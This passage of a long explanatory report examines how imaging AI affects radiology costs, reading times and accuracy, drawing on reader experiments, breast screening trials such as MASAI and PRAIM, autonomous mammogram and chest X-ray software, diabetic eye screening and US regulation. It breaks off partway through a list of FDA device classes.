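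Buying a licence might cost less than employing an engineer, and several tools could share one engineer. Still, only 24% of organisations using imaging AI reported a clear, measured financial gain in Black Book Research's *Black Book RSNA Flash Poll* of 212 hospital and radiology leaders. The other 76% include organisations that believed they had gained but hadn't put a number on it, and others that had never measured, so they didn't necessarily lose money.

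### Tools that spread quickly

Several tools have been installed quickly, including the heart-artery software that dominates the claims studies. It had billing codes in 2018, more than two years before the next group of AI services, according to Manatt, so hospitals could recover its cost. Its lead is partly an artefact, because claims data don't capture the success of tools that nobody bills for.

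Radiotherapy has gone further without that help. Before treatment, someone has to outline the tumour and the organs around it on a scan, so that the beam hits the tumour and avoids the organs. The *ROECSG report* surveyed 80 people, most of them working in American radiation oncology, and found that 85% used AI, chiefly for this outlining. The respondents came from professional meetings and mailing lists, which would favour enthusiasts, so the true share is probably lower. Outlining suits AI well because it is slow and repetitive, clinicians can quickly spot badly drawn lines, and the department that buys the tool also saves the time.

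AI note-taking, which doesn't need to connect to the image archive, was the only application that all 43 health systems in the Duke survey were adopting. Software from scanner manufacturers also has an easier route into hospitals, since it can come with a machine the hospital was already buying. According to IntuitionLabs, GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Canon and United Imaging together hold 342 FDA authorisations for radiology AI, nearly a third of the total. Aidoc, one of the best-known specialist companies, has 31.

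The NHS programme also looks better over time. Networks shared their specifications and mistakes at national meetings, and the number of trusts using the software rose from 24 to 64 in about 20 months. A trust that joins now can copy much of what the first trusts had to work out.

The best reason to expect faster adoption is that individual tools are starting to cover more conditions. Much of the expense of an installation is the same whether the tool looks for one condition or a hundred. If a general CT model had the same running costs as the stroke tool and a hospital used it on 50,000 scans a year, those costs would come to under C$4 per scan, compared with nearly C$38 per patient for 5,000 stroke patients. The hospital would also need one purchase, one security review and one connection instead of dozens of each. Local testing wouldn't shrink as much, because the hospital would still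 have to check each condition on its own patients, and it might wait years to see enough cases of the rare ones.

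## What happens when a radiologist reads with AI

Even a working AI tool saves money only if it helps radiologists read scans faster or make fewer costly mistakes. Assistive AI leaves the decision and the signature to the radiologist, and it also gives them new work. They have to check each mark the software makes and dismiss the ones that don't show a real finding. They also have to judge how far to trust the software, which may be better than they are at some findings and worse at others. And they still have to examine the rest of the scan, because they sign for all of it.

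In a hypothetical example, an X-ray takes 60 seconds to read, the software marks 30% of X-rays, and checking the marks takes 20 seconds. Checking then adds an average of six seconds per X-ray. The software saves time overall only if it saves more than that elsewhere, either by writing part of the report or by letting the radiologist spend less time on unmarked X-rays.

Many of the software's marks turn out to be wrong. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a trial at five English hospital trusts in which the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of 93,326 chest X-rays. When experts reviewed the disputed X-rays, they upheld 1,306 of the software's nodule findings and rejected 5,783. These figures leave out the X-rays on which the software and the report agreed, so the software's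 overall record is better than they suggest. Ignoring the software could also delay some cancer diagnoses. Of the 558 people later diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software called abnormal and the radiologist called normal. They typically waited 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal.

Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and describes himself as an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that he has to make more decisions every day because of AI.

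### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first released in June 2023) describes the most careful experiment on how radiologists read with AI. That version reported that AI predictions did not help uniformly, and the August 2026 version explains why.

The 227 radiologists mostly worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They diagnosed chest X-rays of 324 past patients in four ways: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimate of how likely each medical condition was, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers took the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

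The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with theirs would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took 4% longer, or about seven seconds on a reading of nearly three minutes. The clinical history did improve their accuracy.

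Although its average effect was flat, the AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident. Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as an independent opinion even though both were based on the same X-ray.

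For example, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that raises the probability to 60%, and the AI also gives 60% because of the same shadow. The right answer is still close to 60%, but a radiologist who treated the two estimates as independent evidence would arrive at about 69%. In the researchers' model, this double counting can leave the radiologist worse off than without the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its help.

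"Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence: Experimental Evidence from Radiology" concludes that a hospital would do best to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one AI model from 2019, which gave only probabilities. A more accurate model would be uncertain less often and would probably do less harm, but it would not stop radiologists from double counting evidence, because that mistake comes from how people combine evidence.

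A much smaller test of a newer system found a similar pattern. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system for mammography*, four radiologists averaged 77% accuracy alone and 80% with AI, while the AI alone reached 90%. One radiologist improved from 80% to 100%, and another fell from 75% to 65%. With only four readers, the average gain could be due to chance, but even with AI they were clearly less accurate on average than the AI alone.

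### Five years of pulmonary embolism detection

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines what radiologists do after years of using the same tool with real patients, which an experiment can't show. The tool is software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. A large academic health system introduced the software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists, including about 63,000 scans from after the software arrived.

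Radiologists rejected about 16% of the software's positive findings, but diagnosed a clot in only 2% to 3% of the scans where it found none. They therefore seem much more sceptical of its positive findings than of its negative ones. The two kinds of disagreement were still almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans respectively, because the software finds no clot in far more scans than it flags.

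Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's alarms in the first year, but the rejection rate fell to about 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The study has no independent record of which patients had clots, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Follow-up scans offer a partial check. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the software, 1,375 had another within 30 days:

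- **The radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the software.** On the second scan, both found no clot in 54% of cases and both found one in 15%. In the other 31%, the radiologist again saw a clot that the software didn't.
- **The radiologist had rejected an alarm.** Both found no clot in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. The same disagreement never recurred.

These percentages correspond to only about 48 and 26 patients, and clots can dissolve with treatment or form between scans, so we can't conclude that about half of the radiologists' extra diagnoses were wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36% of cases. About eight alarms that radiologists rejected were followed by a clot that both found on the second scan. The radiologists may have missed those clots on the first scan, or the clots may have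 formed later.

Radiologists differed greatly in how often they rejected the software's alarms. Five years in, the typical radiologist rejected almost none, while a few rejected about half. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans had a median of seven each, and the software flags only about one scan in ten. Women rejected 12% of alarms and men 18%, while experience made no clear difference.

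Agreement with the software also varied with how often radiologists looked at the highlighted image. Those who looked at it for about a quarter of alarms agreed most often, 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely looked and among those who looked for nearly half of alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely looked relied on their own judgement, while those who looked for nearly half found reasons to reject what they saw. The results a hospital gets from such a tool therefore depend on which radiologists are on shift.

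The evidence on productivity is weaker than it appears. The monthly number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while patient deaths stayed about the same, and the researchers see a possible gain in efficiency. But ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's work, and the change may reflect staffing. The study measured speed as the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, which includes all the waiting and went from 3.6 to 3.7 hours. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open, too late to move it up the queue.

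*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* reports a far more favourable result. Radiologists at three centres took 5.26 minutes per scan alone and 2.61 minutes with AI. The hospital study didn't measure reading time, so it doesn't contradict this, but nothing in its results suggests a similar saving across the department.

### Reading times by type of tool

**Detection tools** produce the most mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing. When it found something, the radiologists took as long as before, presumably because they had to check the finding.

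Results for prostate imaging vary even more. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists one study in which the time fell from 170 to 66 seconds, another in which it hardly changed, and a third in which it rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes. The task may explain some of these differences. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for liver lesions on CT scans. AI cut their median time from 38 to 30 seconds when they had to report every lesion, but made almost no difference when they had to report only those that looked like cancer that had spread from the bowel.

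**Triage tools**, which sort the queue, mainly affect how long a scan waits for a radiologist. The LungIMPACT trial tested this by switching the sorting on and off on randomly chosen days. With sorting, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with sorting and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," the principal investigator told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial.

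Triage may do more in an emergency, where a few hours matter. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, whose average hospital stay fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after their hospital introduced AI triage. Shortening a stay by more than a day is worth far more than saving a few seconds of reading. But unlike LungIMPACT, which used random assignment, this study compared stays before and after the AI was introduced, so other changes at the hospital could explain the drop.

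**Drafting tools** take over some of the report writing as well as some of the image reading. The largest tests in routine care come from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, whose own staff built the software. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that began with an AI draft with the same number that did not. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes the group's later work on CT scans. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software at a hospital in Singapore that sorts X-rays and assembles its findings into a report. Two more tests appear in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), by the developers of a CT model, and *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative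 AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, which involved three radiologists.

| Test | Time per report | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays | 189 to 160 seconds | Routine care, by the tool's builders |
| Carey, CT scans | 5.7 minutes less, nearly a quarter | Routine care, by the tool's builders |
| Sridharan and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 minutes to 32 seconds (median) | Repeat readings, by the hospital and partners |
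| *NV-Reason-CT*, CT scans | 26 to 13 minutes | Readers' own reports, to the developers |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows*, chest X-rays | 114 to 105 seconds, not significant | Timed test of three radiologists |

The Northwestern X-ray result is probably the most reliable, even though the team was assessing its own tool. Radiologists at the same hospitals who didn't use the AI drafts got no faster over the period, and reviewers who didn't know which reports had started as drafts rated both kinds about equally. The time saving was still only 15.5%, partly because the drafts needed a lot of editing. Edits typically amounted to 31% of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

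The Singapore result is much larger but harder to interpret. Eight radiologists read the same X-rays twice, four weeks apart and always with AI the second time, and two different computer systems recorded the times. The second session also introduced a structured template, which may have saved time by itself. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi and Siepmann, 2025), an eye-tracking study of eight readers, found that a structured template made reporting more efficient than free text, and that letting AI fill it in improved accuracy. Hospitals might therefore get some of the time savings they credit to AI from a structured template alone.

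Radiologists also respond differently to drafts. In the three-person test, one wrote reports 27% faster with AI, another 11% faster and the third 9% slower, though only the 27% gain was statistically significant.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

In Singapore, the median normal X-ray took two minutes to read without AI and 12 seconds with it. The radiologists may have been quickly confirming what they could see anyway, or they may have been looking less. Sridharan and colleagues set out to measure speed, not accuracy, so their results can't show which. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, so they weren't accepting everything, but they added something the software had missed in only 3.1%. Over-reliance would most likely show up in the rate of added findings, because rejecting a mark is easier than noticing something nobody has marked.

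Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to a machine. The falling rejection rate for pulmonary embolism alarms is consistent with this bias, and so are the results of a trial of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, radiologists in the trial approved a growing share of drafts without changes. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence and called for studies of how that confidence affects diagnosis.

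Researchers can distinguish deserved trust in AI from over-reliance by planting errors and checking whether radiologists catch them. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested three radiologists with simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three deliberate errors. With the drafts, the average time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant rise in clinically important errors. That is mildly reassuring, but a test with three readers could easily miss a real increase. Radiologists can also rely on AI too little, as those in Agarwal's experiment did on average.

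Loss of skill takes longer to develop, and trainees may be the most exposed to it. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) worries less about experts losing skills than about "never-skilling", in which trainees who have AI from the start never work through enough hard cases to develop their own judgement. Wu argues this without data, but it is plausible that the readers who save the most time also lose the most practice. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, junior residents' reading time fell from 70 to 50 seconds with AI, while consultants' fell from 81 to 70.

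Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's answer, as staff in the NHS chest programme do. This protects their judgement but gives up most of the time AI would save. Hospitals that want both the speed and the safeguard will probably have to set aside some cases for practice without AI and accept slower work on those.

### Whether readers learn, and whether drafts save more

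Supporters of these tools can reply that many studies test radiologists who have barely used them. The best evidence for this comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had installed software to detect lung nodules. It compared chest scans with other CT scans that the same radiologists read and the software didn't affect.

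The software appeared to add 0.86 minutes per report across both hospitals, but that figure is hard to trust. Reporting time rose by 0.90 minutes at one hospital, which could be chance, and fell by 1.37 minutes at the other, so the true average should be well below 0.86. A change in the mix of hospitals may have distorted the figure, because the hospital where times fell supplied 21% of the chest scans before the software arrived and 75% afterwards.

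At the hospital where times fell, reports took 0.76 minutes less in the first year and a further 1.83 minutes less in the second, a total saving of about 28%. The other hospital adopted the software later and has no second-year data, so its times may still fall. Radiologists can therefore learn to work faster with a detection tool, but the evidence comes from one hospital. Time doesn't persuade every radiologist to accept these tools, either. In the pulmonary embolism study, the most sceptical radiologists became more accepting for two years and then went back to rejecting about half of the alarms.

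The case for tools that draft reports is stronger. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Langlotz says detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which findings are false, while a draft saves them from starting with a blank page. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models five years of AI use, also counts drafting among the uses with the best return.

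At Northwestern's speeds before AI drafts, a radiologist who did nothing but report could finish about 60 X-rays and 15 CT scans in nine hours. Drafts would save about half an hour on the X-rays and almost an hour and a half on the CT scans, so most of the benefit depends on the CT result, which so far comes from a conference presentation. Radiologists at Northwestern could choose when to use a draft. If they chose the scans where drafts worked best, a hospital that required drafts for every scan would save less time.

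## Replacing a reader: screening trials and autonomous systems

A drafting tool shortens a radiologist's reading, but AI saves more work when it makes a whole reading unnecessary. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in breast cancer screening, because most European programmes use two readers for every mammogram and could drop one.

In double reading, two radiologists (in Britain, sometimes specially trained radiographers) read each woman's images independently. If they disagree, colleagues settle the case in a discussion known as consensus or arbitration. The woman then either gets a normal result or is recalled for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. A second reader improves detection but roughly doubles the reading work, as Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of 26 studies.

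An interval cancer is one found after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled mammogram. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Their rate is the best check on any scheme that cuts the number of readings, because if the remaining reader misses more cancers, interval cancers should rise over the next couple of years.

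### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public screening programme, is the best evidence so far that AI can remove paid work from radiology. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, so at least one person read every mammogram in the trial.

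About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. They also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* reports that they recalled 941 women in the AI group because of mammogram findings and 847 in the control group, with only seven more false positives in the AI group (772 compared with 765). Nearly all of the extra recalls were therefore of women who had cancer. The AI group needed 65 more consensus meetings, a very small increase compared with the 48,444 fewer readings.

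The result for interval cancers required two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases). The team had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met that standard. The 12% lower rate with AI could easily be due to chance.

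Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a larger difference than chance would explain. Specificity was 98.5% in both. But sensitivity also goes up when screening finds cancers that would not have surfaced for years. With about 53,000 women in each group, the radiologists using AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 60 or so might have turned up at the next round, or later, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes an optimistic view of the extra cancers, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The health service has more patients to treat now, and it is unclear whether it will have fewer advanced cancers to treat later.

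### The British and German studies

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement, replacing the second reader with AI. Several of the researchers were from Google, which made the software. The study used past records of 50,000 women at two London screening centres, so it was not a randomised trial and didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it, both with the AI and without.

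After arbitration, the two arrangements were about equally accurate. The AI would have cut human readings by 46%. Xi and Golden (2026) explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the figure is slightly below half because two people still had to read the 8.7% of cases that the software couldn't take, such as those of women with breast implants.

Arbitration offset some of this saving, however, as the number of cases needing it rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. It more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only when readers disagree. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a cut of only about a third at each centre, which is still large.

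Arbitration also wasted much of the AI's potential benefit. The pairs overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, and in 80 of those cases nobody found the cancer until after that round of screening. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, but only 9% were still flagged afterwards. The arbitrators also rejected a great many false alarms, as they were meant to, but a programme that hoped to catch cancers earlier this way would get little of the benefit.

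Germany's PRAIM study, often cited alongside MASAI, is far larger, with 463,094 women at 12 sites, but two radiologists still read every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 radiologists chose, for each mammogram, whether to open it in a viewer with AI. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same.

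Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups of women may have differed. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each mammogram and for what the AI had predicted, which reduces this problem, but only random assignment would resolve it. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the evidence and found that studies without random assignment report larger gains in detection than the trials do, as one would expect if such differences mattered.

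MASAI is therefore the only one of the three that randomised women. Its result seems to hold up in ordinary use. In Denmark's national programme, readers' workload fell by 33.5% with AI, while detection rose and recalls fell, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing AI as the second reader on current patients.

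### What a saved reading is worth

Avoiding these readings may save little money. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*, modelled this change using accuracy data from ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study. They put the staff cost of one reading at £25.11 and the cost of the AI at £5.91 per mammogram, made up of a £2.02 licence and £3.89 for IT, governance and staff oversight. Replacing one of the two readers saves £31 per woman over her lifetime, about 0.4% of what the NHS would otherwise spend on her in the model, including treatment for any breast cancer.

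Even that modest saving depends on the £25.11, which looks high. Hill and Roadevin use an average radiologist's salary of £113,962, or £67 an hour over a 1,700-hour working year, so £25 would pay for more than 20 minutes of a radiologist's time. Radiologists using the AI viewer in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram the software had tagged as normal, and 67 seconds on the others.

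The gap matters a great deal. The readings that MASAI avoided were second looks at lower-risk mammograms, which are presumably among the quickest. If each would have taken 39 seconds, the sums for the trial's AI group at British prices are:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| 48,444 readings avoided, at £25.11 each | about £1.2 million |
| The same readings as 525 hours of a radiologist's salary | about £35,000 |
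| AI for 53,000 women, at £5.91 each | about £313,000 |

On the first line, the AI costs much less than it saves, but on the second it costs more. The true value is probably between the two. Readers are paid for much more than the seconds they spend looking at images, and Hill and Roadevin's figure allows for arbitration and temporary staff. Some British services are so short of readers that they buy readings from outside, and they would save whatever they pay for those. A centre with enough salaried readers would save much less. It might lose money if radiographers, who earn £45,600 on average, had been doing the second readings and radiologists had to do the extra arbitrations.

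A health service could also remove both readers and end up paying more if the software recalled too many healthy women. At the prices in the British model, an ultrasound and a biopsy for one healthy woman cost at least £441, as much as 17 readings even at £25.11 each. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Wang, 2026) models 10,000 women over 50 years and finds that one radiologist with AI would cost $18.86 million, slightly less than the $19.18 million for two radiologists. AI with no radiologist would cost more than either, at $20.53 million. The assumed specificity affects these results most. Hill and Roadevin, however, find AI alone the cheapest option by far, at £160 less per woman than double reading.

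### Where the time went

None of these studies reports that a screening programme cut its staff or its budget. The most detailed account of what happened instead comes from Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm. It does about 78,000 screening examinations a year and replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. Karin Dembrower, who heads its breast radiology department, says in a leaflet by Lunit (2025), the software's maker, that the change ended overtime on evenings and weekends. The wait for a clinical mammogram, which is for women with symptoms, fell from five or six weeks to nothing.

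This is promotional material, and Dembrower led the study that the hospital based its change on, but the account is believable. The hospital presumably saved some overtime pay. It used the rest of the time saved to see patients sooner, which is probably worth more to patients than a small cut in the cost of screening. Gommers also hopes for shorter waits. She told AJMC's *Change is Coming* that AI could make them possible by freeing radiologists for other clinical tasks, and she has also said that the trial does not support replacing health professionals.

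Other programmes plan to screen more women. Spain's Valencian Community has bought Lunit's software and aims to raise the number of women it screens from 250,000 to 400,000 a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Spain's Valencian Community selects Lunit AI software for breast screening program*. With two readers per woman, screening 250,000 women takes 500,000 readings. If AI cut readings by 44%, as in Sweden, screening 400,000 women would take 448,000. The region would screen 60% more women with 10% fewer readings, which would be excellent for public health but save very little on payroll.

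Britain's shortage of radiologists is another reason not to expect a smaller wage bill there. It has about 29% fewer than it needs, so much of the saved time would cover vacant posts, which have no salaries to cut. Beger and colleagues argue that the effect on the number of radiologists cannot be determined from either the Swedish or the British study, because health systems can use the gain to save money or to add capacity. So far, health systems seem to be using it to add capacity.

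### Countries with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist reads each screening mammogram. The European saving comes from a second reading that American clinics never paid for. Leaving out arbitration and the cases that the software can't take, the human readings for every 1,000 women are:

| How AI is used | Where two people read | Where one person reads |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,000 | 1,000 |
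| AI replaces the second reader | 1,000 | Nobody to replace |
| AI adds a second opinion | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Swedish rule: two readers for the riskiest 10%, one for the rest | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Once AI replaces the second reader, a European programme does 1,000 readings, the same number an American clinic does now. The Swedish rule would add 100 readings at the American clinic, because the riskiest mammograms would get two readers instead of one.

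Costs follow the same pattern. At the prices in the British model, a programme with two readers would save £25,110 in staff costs per 1,000 women and pay £5,910 for the AI, for a net saving of £19,200. A clinic with one reader would pay the £5,910 and save nothing, unless its radiologist also read faster. It may still want to pay extra for more accurate reading, since a second opinion would cost under £6 per woman.

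An American clinic could save whole readings only by giving up the one reader it has, at least for some mammograms.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

AI can now legally report some mammograms in Europe without a radiologist. In September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company whose software radiologists used in PRAIM, announced a CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself. A medical device needs this certificate to be sold in the European Union. A radiologist still reads all the other mammograms. An earlier certificate, from October 2025, lets the software act as an independent second reader, which is closer to what the British study tested.

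About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so AI could replace a large share of readings. The AI in PRAIM tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If nobody read those, an American clinic would go from 1,000 readings per 1,000 women to about 430. It would save a smaller share of its radiologists' time, since mammograms tagged as normal take less time to read. In PRAIM's AI group, where the software tagged 59% as normal, those mammograms took up about 46% of the reading time, based on average reading times.

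PRAIM also suggests how many cancers such a system would miss. Radiologists found 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, which is about one for every 10,000 women screened. Eisemann and colleagues simulated a programme in which nobody read those mammograms, and its detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI. The software had also warned radiologists about suspicious scans that they were about to pass as normal, and those warnings led to 204 diagnoses, far more than the 45 that would be missed.

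But this was a calculation on past results. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI as a support for double reading, which is not the use the new certificate covers. The simulation also relied on radiologists who chose when to use the AI. A randomized trial like MASAI, with two years of follow-up for interval cancers, would be much more convincing.

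Vara monitors each site's detection and recall rates, and its system returns the site to full radiologist reading if these rates move outside set limits. This is a sensible precaution, but a missed cancer may take a year or more to show up, and the software could clear thousands of other mammograms in that time. The company does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, and national screening guidelines would have to allow it first.

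Stockholm is moving faster, with a more cautious form of autonomous reading. Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would provide "autonomous second reading" there, according to Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*. Because the software is the second reader, a radiologist presumably still looks at every mammogram, which would make it different from Vara's new mode despite the name. Amy Patel, a breast radiologist in Missouri, told Hall that she doubts the evidence and the rules are strong enough yet to justify removing a human reader, though she does not think autonomous screening is inherently a bad idea.

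### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays reached this stage earlier, in 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU clearance for ChestLink, which reports on scans without a radiologist (The Verge Today, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). The tool reports only on X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and people read the rest.

How much work autonomous software removes depends on how readily it clears X-rays as normal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested such software on past chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software correctly left 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, but it also left most of the normal ones. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. That was just 7.8% of the total, because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays.

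A department with the same mix of patients could skip about 78 readings in every 1,000. Even at two minutes each, roughly what a normal X-ray took to read without AI in the Singapore study, that would save only about two and a half hours. Clinics that see healthier people, such as those having an X-ray before starting a job, could automate a larger share.

In England's chest X-ray programme, staff still assess every X-ray themselves, so the software removes no readings. Even a more accurate model that could clear many more normal X-rays than the Danish study's did would save no readings under that rule.

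### Diabetic eye screening

Doctors have accepted diagnosis by software alone for longer in eye care than in any other field. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without a clinician interpreting the images, whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

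Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in the trial that led to its authorisation. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. If 10% of a clinic's diabetic patients had the disease, the system would refer about 171 in every 1,000, 87 of them correctly. It would send the other 829 home without a specialist's examination, including 13 who had the disease. In theory, that would replace more than four fifths of the specialists' screening work.

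Medicare has a billing code for the test and first set a national rate for 2022, at roughly $45. Uptake has still been slow. The test was one of the two AI devices with more than 10,000 paid claims in Wu and colleagues' study, but some 38 million Americans have diabetes. A small clinic has to buy a camera and train someone to use it, and may not see enough diabetic patients to cover those costs at $45 per test.

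The effect on access is much better. In a trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their usual appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had the examination within six months.

That is a large gain for patients, but it may cost the insurer more. Suppose a specialist's examination costs $120, an invented but plausible figure. If 220 of every 1,000 patients go, the insurer pays $26,400. If all 1,000 have the AI test instead, it pays $45,000, plus the cost of specialist examinations for everyone the software refers. Each AI test costs less than half as much as a specialist's examination, but the total rises because most of these patients previously had no check. The insurer might recover the difference over the years if the extra tests prevent enough blindness.

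## Why a doctor must still review the result: regulation, liability and professional influence

An American clinic that trusted its software completely would still need a doctor to interpret most of its scans. The FDA controls which uses a company may market the software for, the states control who may diagnose patients, and Medicare controls which services it pays for. Doctors also have reasons to keep checking, since patients can sue them over a missed finding and many earn a fee for each reading.

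### Clearance, licences and payment

The FDA clears a device for a stated use. Most radiology AI falls into classes whose legal definitions assume that a clinician will read the scan:

- Triage software alerts clinicians to scans that look urgent, but it may not take any scan out of the reading queue.
- Detection software marks areas that may be abnormal, and companies may not sell it as a replacement for the radiologist's review.
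- Diagnostic software rates how suspicious a lesion looks, while the clinician decides on the diagnosis and treatment.

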